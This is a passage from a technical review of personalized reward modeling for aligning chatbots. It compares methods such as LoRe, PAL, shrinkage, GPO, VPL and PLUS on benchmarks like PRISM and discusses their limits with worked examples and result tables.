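LoRe requires each rater's weights to be zero or more and to sum to 1. With two base functions, this leaves one free number per rater, and every rater falls somewhere between a person who cares only about detail and one who cares only about warmth. The first would prefer A to B with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.27, so the prediction for any rater must lie within that range.

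The limit matters most when the base functions agree. Suppose response C scores (1, 2), one point higher than B on each function. The gap between them is then 1 for every permitted weight vector, so the model predicts that every rater prefers C 73% of the time. The model cannot represent a rater who finds detail off-putting. If weights may be negative, that rater can have weights of (−1, 0.2) and prefer B with probability 0.69.

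Shenfeld and colleagues do not restrict the sign or sum of the weights, so the size of the weights can also reflect how decisive a rater is. A rater with weights (1.6, 0.4) has the same tastes as one with (0.8, 0.2) but picks A over B 94% of the time instead of 80%. Freedman starts from LoRe but drops its limit on the weights so that some raters can penalise a quality that others reward. In her simulations, the weights for the moral value of equality are centred on −1.0 for 16th-century traditionalists and +1.2 for 21st-century progressives.

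A model with non-negative weights can still represent opposite tastes if training finds two base functions that score in opposite directions. This takes a separate function for each direction, and training will learn both only if enough raters on the original panel held the opposite taste. If a rater added later has a taste that nobody on the panel shared, the model can only fit that rater within the range the panel defined.

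### Adding a new rater

The developer adds a new rater much as in a model with rater vectors, by collecting a few comparisons from that person and fitting only their weights. With the base functions fixed, this is logistic regression, which avoids the false solutions that can arise in the joint fit.

With very few answers, however, the most likely weights are usually extreme. Suppose a new rater has compared only A and B and picked A. Under LoRe's limits the gap is 2w₁ − w₂, which is largest when w₁ is 1, so the best fit puts all the weight on detail. A rater whose true weights are (0.3, 0.7) would pick A 48% of the time, and that choice would lead to the wrong extreme. Without limits on the weights, there is no best fit, because increasing w₁ always makes the recorded choice more likely.

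Shenfeld and colleagues deal with this by keeping the penalty on large weights and choosing each question based on the previous answers. If a newcomer has seen only pairs of responses with equal warmth, their answers don't show how much weight they give it, so the next pair should differ in warmth. After each answer, the method finds the combination of weights that is still most uncertain and generates two responses that differ as much as possible along it. It needs 10 to 20 questions per person.

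In tests where language models played users with different tastes, five answers were enough for the personal model to beat a standard reward model. With real people, the team used the fitted rewards to steer GPT-4o, and participants preferred the steered answers to its default ones 67% of the time. It is unclear how much the personal weights contributed, because steering towards any decent reward model might beat the default answers. A comparison with answers steered by a pooled model would settle the question.

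### People as ideal points

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a different model of preference, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response lies closer to it. PAL learns K prototype points from all raters and places each rater's ideal point at a weighted average of them, again with non-negative weights that sum to 1, so that it doesn't have to learn each person's point from scratch.

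The ideal-point model suits tastes with a "just right" value. Suppose two prototypes have ideal summary lengths of 50 and 200 words. A rater with weights (0.6, 0.4) has an ideal length of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200 = 110 words and dislikes both shorter and longer summaries. If reward falls with the squared distance from the ideal length, giving each prototype its own reward function and mixing the functions with the same weights, as LoRe does, also produces a reward that peaks at 110 words. PAL's first version differs because it passes the ideal point through a neural network before measuring distance. In the second version, each prototype is a mapping that depends on the prompt, so a rater can want different things from a poem and a tax question. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of the weighted sum of reward functions.

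Chen and colleagues tested PAL on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using artificial choices in which a majority group of raters always prefers the longer summary and a minority always prefers the shorter. PAL predicted 92.8% of choices by raters from the training data and 91.6% of choices by held-out raters, from whom it had ten comparisons each. An earlier method, which tunes a chatbot with a learned representation of each known user, predicted 91.0% for training raters but only 55.3% for held-out ones. PAL had two prototypes, the same as the number of rules, and ten comparisons are easily enough to show which of the two rules a rater follows.

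### A learned starting point

Chen and colleagues suggest giving someone with no answers yet the average weights of the known raters. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) train the starting point instead. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses the same weighted sum, with two base functions.

For each training rater, the procedure starts from shared weights w₀ and adjusts them by one small step using a tenth of that person's comparisons. It then tests the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths and changes w₀ and the base functions to improve those predictions. After many rounds, one step from w₀ on a few answers leads to good predictions for most people. For a new rater, the procedure adjusts w₀ in the same way, with one step or a few.

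Averages favour raters who are easy to predict, so Cai's team also gives extra emphasis to those who are not. Within each small batch of raters, the procedure multiplies each rater's test loss by a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the loss. The weight is 0.5 for a rater at the batch's threshold and 0.88 for one whose loss is a full unit above it. The team first tried ignoring the easier raters altogether, but that did worse.

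Cai and colleagues compared their method with LoRe, PAL and a pooled model on PRISM, much as Bose and colleagues had done for LoRe. Both teams kept the roughly 1,290 participants with at least six conversations and split them at random into training and held-out raters. They used half of each person's comparisons for fitting and half for testing. Both also used numbers from the same ready-made reward model. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

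| Model | Bose and colleagues, training raters | Bose and colleagues, held-out raters | Cai and colleagues, training raters | Cai and colleagues, held-out raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 58.8 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Pooled model | 64.0 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 61.4 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | not tested | not tested | 64.8 | 64.9 |

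In the first half of the table, LoRe scores ten points above the pooled model for people who gave only a few comparisons. In the second half, it scores below the pooled model. Results for the same method on the same dataset differ by eight points, several times the variation that either team found between random splits, so the difference must come from how the teams prepared the comparisons or fitted the models. Each team was promoting its own method and ran the competing methods itself. The lower figures look more plausible. They agree with *PRISM-X*, in which participants noticed little benefit from personal tuning. Bose's team also had only about four comparisons per person, and a ten-point gain from so few would be remarkable.

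Meta Reward Modeling beats the pooled model by about half a point. Cai and colleagues also report 65.3%, but with a newer ready-made reward model underneath. Removing the learned starting point lowered accuracy among held-out raters from 64.9% to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's, while removing the extra emphasis on hard raters lowered it to 64.5%. So nearly all of the benefit comes from the learned starting point.

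Raters who have made more comparisons gain slightly more from personal weights. The Reddit summaries also come with real choices from 40 paid workers, each of whom labelled thousands of pairs. With 150 comparisons per training worker, LoRe scored 66.5% and the pooled model 63.7% in Bose's test, while in Cai's test they scored 68.6% and 68.1%. Meta Reward Modeling reached 69.3%.

LoRe scored highest on a third test, in which Bose and colleagues created 2,000 simulated users by giving each one a random weighted sum of ten existing reward models. When each user followed mostly one of the ten, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices, compared with 86.4% for the pooled model. The test shows that LoRe can recover such weighted sums from 45 comparisons per user, but it doesn't show whether real people's preferences have this structure.

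### Shrinkage, the middle ground

Using a learned starting point means assuming that a person about whom little is known is probably typical. Shrinkage is an older statistical method that makes this assumption more explicit. It moves an estimate for one person towards the average of everyone, and moves it further when the person has supplied less data. *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), a 2026 workshop paper, applies shrinkage to the scores of reward models.

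The method leaves the shared reward model alone and learns how each rater translates its scores into their own ratings. For rater j it assumes

rating = αⱼ × score + βⱼ + noise

where the offset βⱼ says how generous the rater is and the slope αⱼ how strongly their ratings respond to quality. A separate fit for each rater would follow the noise in a handful of ratings, and a single line for everyone would ignore the differences. PEBS takes a blend of the two:

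estimate = ω × (rater's own fit) + (1 − ω) × (average of all raters), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

The variance τ² measures how much raters truly differ, and the variance V measures how uncertain this rater's own fit is. The method estimates both from the data.

Suppose raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 0–100 scale (τ² = 100), and individual ratings scatter around a rater's own line with a standard deviation of 20 points. After one rating, V is 400 and ω is 0.2. After four ratings, V is 100 and ω is 0.5, so a rater whose first four ratings averaged 20 points above the norm receives an offset of +10. After 16 ratings, ω is 0.8, and the offset depends mostly on the rater's own ratings. The method ranges from full pooling at ω = 0 to a separate model for each rater at ω = 1, and the data determine where each rater falls in that range.

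The PEBS test used 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained on everyone's comparisons produced the shared scores, and the test compared predictions with each participant's remaining ratings. It used root mean squared error, which resembles the average distance between predicted and actual ratings but gives large misses more weight.

| Method | Error on the 0–100 scale |
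|---|---|
| Shared scores without any adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage cut the error by 8.58% compared with one pooled line for everybody, and by 7.55% when tested on later ratings, which is how it would be used. It beat separate lines for 77.3% of participants. Its average advantage over separate lines is modest because most PRISM participants gave plenty of ratings. The advantage is larger for newcomers, since separate lines need 20 ratings to match the pooled line, while shrinkage beats it with five. At around three ratings, shrinkage was worse than the pooled line, so the paper recommends waiting until a rater has given five before using it.

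Most of the improvement came from adjusting for how generously each rater scores. Shrinking only the offsets gave an improvement of 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes gave 0.74%. The correction left the share of correctly predicted comparisons at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two scores. For the same reason, any two raters in PEBS would rank a set of responses the same way, so PEBS shows how well shrinkage handles raters with few ratings but very little about differences in taste. A developer who wants to model those differences has to shrink each rater's weights on several base functions towards those of the typical person. Meta Reward Modeling does this in effect by taking only one small step from the shared start. Shenfeld's penalty on large weights instead shrinks them towards zero, where a rater is indifferent between all responses.

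Shrinkage helped 71.9% of the participants and hurt the other 28.1%. Someone with few ratings and unusual habits gets a line that is too close to the average, and if the people who give few ratings come mostly from one under-represented group, the errors fall on that group. The paper advises auditing minority raters wherever decisions depend on rare extreme views. On a second dataset, where the paper grouped ratings by prompt, shrinkage more than doubled the error for shared scores from two of the four language models tested.

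### Base functions a person can read

A rater's weights describe the rater only if each base function stands for something, and the algebra above shows that an ordinary fit doesn't guarantee this. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to get functions with a recognizable role. It uses a mixture of experts, in which several small reward models, the experts, sit on top of one language model and a router sets each expert's weight. The result is another weighted sum, but unlike in LoRe, the weights depend on the prompt and are the same for every rater until the developer adapts the router to an individual.

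With the usual training, these models weighted all the experts almost equally, and the experts gave similar scores. Wang and colleagues added three terms to the training loss. The first rewards the router for relying on few experts for any one prompt, the second rewards it for using all the experts equally often over a whole batch, and the third penalizes experts whose score gaps rise and fall together.

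They tried this on a public set of preferences about questions from 16 subject areas, which they sorted into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) without showing the categories to the model. To measure how cleanly the experts specialized, they took the 50 test questions that the router sent most strongly to each expert and counted how many belonged to the expert's main category. The share was 84.8% with the extra terms and 60.8% without them. Each expert also beat the average expert by 5.6 points on its own category, an advantage that disappeared in the ordinary model. But the extra terms lowered accuracy. The model predicted 70.2% of choices correctly, compared with 72.9% for the ordinary mixture and 70.7% for a single reward model. On a larger and more varied collection of preferences, the loss was about one point.

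The legible experts were also easier to recombine. For each of seven qualities that a response might have, such as humour or scientific rigour, the researchers updated only the router, using 50 comparisons by a rater who prizes that quality. Average accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with 9.6 points to 53.5% for the ordinary mixture. Each of these raters represents a single quality taken to an extreme, though. For simulated users who mix several preferences, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, while the ordinary mixture's fell slightly.

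The experts' labels also limit how much a designer can learn about a rater. Wang's team had a language model summarize each expert's typical prompts, which produced descriptions such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". These descriptions identify the prompts an expert handles, but not what it favors in an answer. A change in a rater's router weights therefore shows which kinds of question they differ from the crowd on more clearly than it shows what they want instead.

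### Disagreements that the shared functions miss

All of these methods assume that a few shared functions can capture how people in a population disagree, but the evidence for this is thin. Cai and colleagues varied the number of base functions and found that two did slightly better than one, and that adding more made no further difference. People's disagreements about chatbot replies may have only one or two main directions, but it is equally possible that ten or so noisy comparisons per person are too few to reveal a third. The Reddit workers made about 4,000 comparisons each, so a better test would be to train a separate full model on one worker's comparisons and measure how far it outperforms the same worker's weighted sum.

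Low accuracy for the worst-predicted people is hard to interpret because it may be largely due to chance. In Cai's PRISM test, the tenth of participants whom the models predicted worst had an accuracy of about 38%, well below chance, and the team interprets this as a failure on people with atypical preferences. But if every participant were predictable at exactly 65% and each had ten test comparisons, about half the number the median participant made, the tenth with the lowest measured accuracy would still average 37%. The extra emphasis on hard raters raised the figure for held-out raters from 37.2% to 37.9%, within the variation between repeated runs. A rater can also be hard to predict because they contradict themselves, in which case extra emphasis trains the model to fit noise.

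The assumption excludes raters who care about something the base functions don't measure. In the two-function example, suppose two messages of condolence both score (1, 1) on detail and warmth, but only one mentions prayer. Whatever a rater's weights, positive or negative, the model predicts that they are equally likely to choose either message. If a rater always chooses the religious one, even a thousand such comparisons won't let their weights capture that preference, because adding a rater doesn't change the base functions. If the religious message scores slightly lower on both functions, say (0.8, 0.9), LoRe's limits on the weights force the model to predict that every rater, including this one, prefers the secular message.

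Whether a function for religious content exists depends on the raters whose preferences trained the model. In LoRe's loss, a concern shared by 20 of 1,000 raters affects about 2% of the terms, so when only a few functions are available, training will fit them to disagreements that divide many people. The functions' inputs can also miss minority concerns. Where the base functions are weighted sums of numbers from a ready-made reward model, they can only capture distinctions that those numbers preserve, and that model was trained on pooled preferences.

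The method therefore fails to represent raters who disagree with the panel about something that few others on it care about. More answers from them would not help; the developer has to recruit more people like them and retrain the base functions. Shrinkage also distorts the models of raters with common tastes who have given few answers, but those models become more accurate as the raters answer more questions.

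## Reward models that infer a person or group from a few answers

Personal reward models built from shared functions need a small fit for each new person. Other models are trained beforehand on many other people's answers, and their weights then stay fixed. They take a few of the new person's past answers as input, along with a new question or response, and predict that person's judgment of it. Researchers call this in-context adaptation.

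Reward models can infer the preferences of a person or group from a few past answers, just as the language models that predicted raters' labels did from examples in the prompt. The designs differ mainly in how they use those answers. Some use them as they are, some compress them into a hidden vector, and some turn them into a written description.

### Group preference optimization

In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) applied the idea to opinion surveys. They wanted to use a group's answers to a few questions to predict its answer to another. A group could be a country, a demographic category or a single person.

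Suppose a survey asks how worried people are about climate change and offers four answers. Zhao's team combines the question with each answer and passes the four texts through a language model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, x. Each x is paired with y, the share of the group that chose that answer. A group that has answered 500 such questions supplies 2,000 pairs of x and y.

The team then trains a separate, much smaller network on these pairs. It is a transformer, the type of network inside language models, and has six layers. Training repeats these steps:

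1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Split the group's data at random into context and targets, varying the amount of context each time. All the answers to one question go on the same side.
3. Give the network the context pairs in full, and the x of each target with a zero in place of its y.
4. Have the network predict the missing shares, and adjust its weights to bring the predictions closer to the real ones.
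5. Start again with another group.

In symbols, training looks for the weights that maximize

L = E [ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x₁ … xₙ, y₁ … yₘ) ]

where the sum runs over the targets, from i = m + 1 to n, and E is the average over random groups and random amounts of context, m. Each term is the log of the probability that the network gives to a real share, when it has the first m shares and none of the others. The split changes every time, so the network can't rely on one fixed set of questions. It has to learn how answers go together, for instance that groups worried about the climate also tend to favor certain taxes. For a new group, the developer supplies a few answered questions as context and reads off the predictions for the rest.

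A language model's transformer normally receives a marker for each word's position, since word order affects meaning. Survey answers have no meaningful order, so Zhao's team left the markers out. Each transformer layer updates an item by adding up information from other items, weighted by relevance. Without position markers, the weights depend only on the items' contents, and a sum is the same in any order, so shuffling the context doesn't change the predictions.

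Without position markers, the network has no way to match each y to its x, so the team joined each pair into a single item. They also made each target's prediction use the context but not the other targets, so the prediction for one question doesn't depend on which others the developer asks at the same time. In one test, group preference optimization (GPO) scored 0.80 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match with the real survey shares. An ordinary transformer, with position markers and with each item drawing only on earlier ones, scored 0.77 to 0.78.

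### How well it predicted survey answers

The main tests used two survey collections. One has 500 questions on which American groups often disagree, with answers from 22 groups such as Southerners, college graduates and Hindus. The other has 2,554 questions, with answers from 14 countries. Zhao and colleagues trained the network on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest. They gave it 15 answered questions per test group when the text came from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and 20 when it came from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

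For the American surveys, the score is based on how far a prediction would have to move to match the real answers. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four answers from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the model predicts 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. To correct the prediction, 10% of the group must move three steps along the scale, a distance of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The largest possible distance is 3, so the score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9. Even guessing 25% for every answer would score 0.83 here, so differences between good methods look small.

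On the American surveys, the next best method was a language model that the team had fine-tuned to predict a group's answers from examples in its prompt. GPO scored 7.1% higher on average. With Alpaca, GPO scored between 0.92 and 0.95, which puts the other method at about 0.87, so GPO closed roughly half of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1. Across the 14 countries, GPO scored 8.4% higher than the next best method. The country surveys use a different measure of the distance between predicted and actual answers, because their answers often have no natural order.

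Zhao's team also built a separate reward model for each group. They added a new output layer to the language model and trained it on the group's 15 or 20 questions to predict the share of the group choosing each answer. This did worse than fine-tuning the language model on the same answers, and the team suspects overfitting. Fifteen questions with four answers each supply only 60 numbers, and many settings of the model's weights can reproduce those numbers yet give different predictions for other questions. Fine-tuning uses equally little data, but it probably suffers less because the language model already gives the answers sensible probabilities, whereas a new output layer has to learn its scores from scratch. GPO avoids the problem by learning from other groups how answers go together.

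Adding a description of the group to each item lowered the network's scores by one or two hundredths in every version of the test. There were 22 groups in all, and the network had trained on at most 17 or 18 descriptions, which is too few to learn what a label such as "Jewish" or "income above $100,000" implies about opinions.

The test on individuals used 100 respondents from each of 15 surveys, with 12 of each person's answers as context for predicting the other 18. GPO trained on 40% of the respondents and predicted the answers of the rest more accurately than the other methods tested on all 15 topics. The researchers ran the methods that need separate training for each person on only one topic, since the full test would have meant training about a thousand models. In-context adaptation is more practical because it doesn't need this separate training.

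These tests are easier than predicting judgments of chatbot replies. Every target was an answer to a multiple-choice question in English. A group's shares are also averages over many respondents, which removes most of the inconsistency that makes single raters hard to predict. The American groups overlap, because one respondent can be a woman, a Southerner and a Democrat. A group left out of training therefore still contains people whose answers helped to train the network. Zhao and colleagues held out groups, but all groups answered the same survey, so the network had probably trained on other groups' answers to the test questions.

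Zhao and colleagues describe, but did not test, a way to extend the method to free text. The network would use a person's past comparisons to predict which of two new replies that person prefers. Software would generate several replies, predict the winner of every pair and send the reply with the most predicted wins.

### A hidden variable for each person

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model for comparisons between long responses. It assumes that each person's preferences depend on a hidden variable z, a list of numbers, and estimates z from a few of that person's comparisons.

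Variational preference learning (VPL) has two trained parts, an encoder and a reward network. A language model first turns each prompt and response into numbers. The encoder takes several of one person's comparisons, each a chosen and a rejected response, and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve over z. The reward network takes a value of z drawn from this curve, along with a new response, and outputs that person's reward for the response. The reward then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual.

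Both parts train together, on everybody's comparisons, to maximize

E [ log p(chosen preferred to rejected | z) − β × KL(q(z | answers), p(z)) ]

The first term is higher when z helps predict the person's choices. The second term penalizes the distance between the person's curve, q, and a standard bell curve, p, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The curve p represents someone about whom nothing is known. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

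For a hidden variable with a single number, a curve with a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5 has a penalty of 1.44. Raising the predicted probability of a real choice from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the first term by 0.59. If β is 1, the gain from such a confident estimate of z exceeds the penalty only if the estimate improves the prediction of at least three choices this much. Otherwise, the encoder does better with a curve closer to the standard one. The penalty therefore works like shrinkage, keeping estimates for people whose answers reveal little close to the typical person.

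The spread also measures the model's uncertainty, so the software can choose the questions whose answers should reduce it most. In simulated tasks where users wanted a robot to go to different locations, choosing questions this way let the robot reach the same performance with half as many.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and Poddar's team found that the rewards for different values of z had very different scales. The same problem affects anyone who wants to combine several people's rewards. The team replaced each raw reward with the probability that the person would prefer the response to a randomly chosen alternative. This probability is a Borda count for one person and always lies between 0 and 1.

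For chatbots, Poddar's team tested the method on simulated users because they knew of no large dataset with the opinions of diverse people. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses separately for helpfulness, honesty and other qualities. One simulated user always preferred the more helpful response and another the more honest one, and the team kept only the comparisons on which these two users disagreed. A pooled model can do no better than chance on such data, and it scored 49.8%. VPL scored 74.7% when given two to eight of a user's answers to a fixed set of questions. With four types of user, VPL scored 61.5% and the pooled model 53.5%.

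VPL still did better than the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of each user's answers. When they reversed half, the answers contained no information and VPL matched the pooled model. But in the two-user test the encoder only has to distinguish two types of user, so the test does not show whether a few answers can place a real person among thousands of possible outlooks.

### When the model ignores the hidden variable

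The encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by outputting the standard curve for everyone. The reward network then learns to ignore z, and the model behaves like a pooled one. This failure, called posterior collapse, is well known in other models of this type.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports this problem in VPL. The encoder placed the types of user far apart on Pets, a simple dataset in which users prefer different animals, but placed all the UltraFeedback users in one cluster. Kim and Kim think that noisy comparisons of long texts are hard to compress into a few numbers, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward network learns to ignore it. The network also sees the full prompt and response, which is enough to make passable predictions for all users.

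One test for collapse swaps the chosen and rejected response in each of a user's comparisons to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A working encoder should place the two users far apart. On the Pets data, the encoder with Llama 3.2 3B gave them distributions with means of opposite sign and nearly the same spread. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it gave them nearly identical distributions, so it had extracted nothing about their preferences even on this simple dataset.

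Their remedy adds the test to training as a penalty that pushes the means of z for each user and the imaginary opposite towards opposite signs while keeping their spreads alike. Two other changes let the distribution of z be more complex than a bell curve and adjust how strongly z affects the reward. Kim and Kim report that the combination reduces collapse and improves predictions.

Other teams have also had trouble with VPL. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes training runs on two simulated robot tasks in which the encoder's output stopped being a valid number. *VISTA* (2026), which infers a person's values from a few survey answers, adopts Kim and Kim's penalty against collapse. It also restores some fitting by adjusting the mean of each person's z for 100 steps after the encoder's estimate, so that it agrees better with their answers,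 because one encoder for the whole population can be slightly wrong about each person. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares models that only read a person's past comparisons with models that also adjust their weights to fit those comparisons. These adjustments take time for each new user, which in-context adaptation was meant to save.

### A written description in place of a vector

Language models handle text better than arbitrary numbers, so a developer might represent a person in words. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS). One language model, the summarizer, reads a few of a person's past conversations and writes a description of at most 50 or 100 words. The reward model reads this description before it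 scores a new response.

An ordinary language model can write such descriptions without training, but it may miss the details that matter. In the Pets data, where each user prefers either cats or dogs, an untrained summarizer described one user as liking "short, factual information", which doesn't help predict which animal they prefer. PLUS uses reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to write descriptions that help the reward model predict users' choices. Given a description, the reward model predicts which of two responses the user chose, and the summarizer's reward is the log of the probability assigned to the actual choice. The reward is −0.22 if that probability is 0.8 and −0.69 if it is 0.5. The reward model then trains on the new descriptions, and training continues to alternate between the two models.

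Predictions were much more accurate when the summarizer and the reward model were trained together. On the simulated users who prefer helpfulness or honesty, two 3-billion-parameter models trained this way correctly predicted 69.9% of choices. A reward model of the same size trained on descriptions by GPT-4o, a far more capable model, predicted 59.3%. Training only the summarizer gave an accuracy of about 50% or lower.

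The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly in Nam's tests, all with a reward model of half a billion parameters. The range-of-scores model, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, represents disagreement without using anyone's identity. The in-context model takes the person's past comparisons directly as input. The last row is for a reward model given the simulated user's real preference, or the PRISM participant's own ratings of what matters in a chatbot.

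| Model | Helpfulness or honesty | Cats or dogs | New animals | PRISM, known people | PRISM, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 58.1 | 44.2 | 49.5 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Range of scores | 58.5 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 58.4 | 100 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| In-context | 59.6 | 100 | 72.5 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| PLUS, untrained summarizer | 59.9 | 96.2 | 85.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS | 69.4 | 99.8 | 93.7 | 62.9 | 59.7 |
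| Stated preference | 69.1 | 100 | 100 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

VPL is barely better than the pooled model in the first column, although Poddar's team found a gap of 25 points between them on much the same benchmark. Collapse would explain this result. Careless use of VPL is an unlikely reason, since Wan and Natasha Jaques worked on both papers, and Nam's team used the original code and tried several training settings.

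The column for new animals shows that a description in words can capture preferences that a vector may miss. The models were trained on people who prefer cats or dogs, then tested on people who prefer rabbits or birds. VPL's vector had only needed to separate cat lovers from dog lovers, so it could not represent a taste for rabbits, and accuracy fell to chance. A summarizer can write "rabbits", and the reward model can match that word to the new responses. PLUS predicted 93.7% of choices correctly, and 85.8% even with an untrained summarizer.

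PLUS also needs less data from each person, because it can work without rejected responses. VPL requires pairs of chosen and rejected responses, but chatbot users normally see one reply at a time. When Nam's team gave PLUS only the chosen responses, its accuracy on the helpfulness-or-honesty users fell by one point, to 68.3%.

### Real people and newcomers

The advantage of PLUS largely disappears with real people. Nam's team trained the models on 1,000 PRISM participants. When the models predicted choices in a new conversation by someone whose earlier conversations they had trained on, PLUS was three points better than the pooled model. It was three points worse than the pooled model on 308 new people.

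Neither gap is firm evidence. If each test used about 1,000 comparisons, as the paper's list of dataset sizes suggests, each figure has a margin of error of about three points. The pooled model's score also differs by three points between the two groups. But nothing in the table suggests that giving a model information about a new person helps. The best score on new people, 65.3%, came from the range-of-scores model, which is given no information about the person. Nam and colleagues believe that the models without personal information do well by predicting what the majority would choose, and that PRISM is too small for its variety of participants.

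The participants' own statements did no better. A reward model given each new participant's survey ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity predicted 62.3% of their choices, slightly fewer than the pooled model. Either the ratings are poor predictors of which reply a person will pick, or the small reward model could not use them.

For new people, using a more capable model made more difference than adding a description. Nam's team asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to pick the response that a participant had preferred, with and without a description that PLUS had written.

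| Conversations | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with description | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known people, values | 65.7 | 77.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Known people, controversial topics | 52.2 | 73.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| New people | 65.9 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

GPT-4.1 with no information about the person was right 74.4% of the time for new people, about nine points above the best trained reward model. The descriptions helped GPT-4o considerably, but they helped GPT-4.1 by about three points with known people and not at all with new ones. Descriptions may matter less as the underlying model gets better at judging what people generally like, and models have improved a good deal since these two.

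Nam's team also had GPT-4o write replies for the 308 new participants, once with the PLUS description and once without. The reward model that reads people's survey ratings scored the personalized replies higher in 72% of the comparisons. No participants judged the replies, and that model predicts new people's actual choices correctly only 62.3% of the time. In *PRISM-X*, where real participants were the judges, personal tuning brought only a marginal gain.

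### Building the record through dialogue

PLUS, VPL and GPO all start from answers a person has already given and assume those answers reflect settled preferences. Research on decision-making suggests that people often work out what they want while someone is asking them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) therefore collects the answers in a conversation meant to help people think.

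In the first of their two studies, 21 participants judged whether a simulated farmer on a small grid was behaving respectfully towards its neighbours as it picked apples. The conversation went through these steps:

1. The software sorts sample behaviours into clusters and shows one typical example from each. The participant judges whether each is respectful and explains why.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guesses which features the participant is relying on, such as whether the farmer stays in its own orchard, and proposes others that they might consider.
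3. The participant confirms or rejects each suggestion, and can start again if their view has changed.
4. The language model estimates the probability that the participant would call each of a new set of behaviours respectful, and asks about the one it is least sure of. A behaviour with estimates of 0.55 for "respectful" and 0.45 for "disrespectful" would come before one with 0.9 and 0.1.

The whole conversation, which took 16 minutes on average, then serves as the reward model. To judge a new behaviour, the software gives the language model the full record and prompts it to predict whether this participant would call the behaviour respectful.

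The second study used nine participants and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one set of people or another. In both studies, participants labelled 50 more cases after the conversation. Blair and colleagues compared their method with a language model that received the participant's judgments and explanations without the reflective steps, and with small neural networks trained on up to 30 labels per participant. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. For the farming study, this figure is the average of the accuracy on respectful cases and the accuracy on disrespectful cases, so chance is 50.

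| Method | Respectful farming | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68 | 65 |
| Judgments and explanations only | 59 | 53 |
| Small network for each participant | 59 | 79 |
| Small pooled network | 48 | 77 |

Reflection added 9 points in the farming study and 12 in the driving study, though the second figure comes from nine people and has a wide margin of error (4 to 27 points). The networks had a large lead on the driving dilemmas. Participants agreed more on these dilemmas, which suits a pooled model, and the software could represent each dilemma with just 26 numbers.

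In the farming study, the pooled network failed because people meant different things by "respect". Blair and colleagues counted 12 features across participants, and only one pair of participants used the same set. One participant cared only about whether the farmer stayed in its own area, while three used seven features each. Most participants ranked their features or attached conditions to them, and some features covered several steps, such as collecting garbage before apples. A model would need many labelled examples to infer a rule like that, which a person can state in a sentence.

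Several participants said that the examples and the model's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Blair and colleagues treat this as a success, since reflection is supposed to refine people's views. But participants labelled the 50 cases after the conversation, so if the language model had persuaded someone to care about a feature, their labels would agree with the model better than their original views would have. Some of the 9-point gain could therefore come from the model changing participants' views. Comparing against labels collected before the conversation would show how much.

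### Checking and correcting the model's picture of a person

When a developer uses any of these models to represent someone, that person has an interest in knowing what the model has inferred about them and correcting any errors. The four designs differ more in how easily people can do this than in accuracy.

| | What represents the person | What the person can check | How the person can correct it |
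|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | their past answers | the answers, but not what the model infers from them | change or delete an answer |
| VPL | a hidden vector | only the resulting predictions | give more answers |
| PLUS | a short description | the description | edit the text (proposed, not tested) |
| Reflective dialogue | the whole conversation | the conversation, including the model's guesses | reject a guess during the conversation |

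People can't tell by looking at a vector of 512 numbers, the size Nam's team used for VPL, whether it describes them fairly. A developer can at least test whether the vector contains anything about the person, either with Kim and Kim's swap or by giving the model someone else's vector. If the predictions stay the same, the model isn't using information about the individual.

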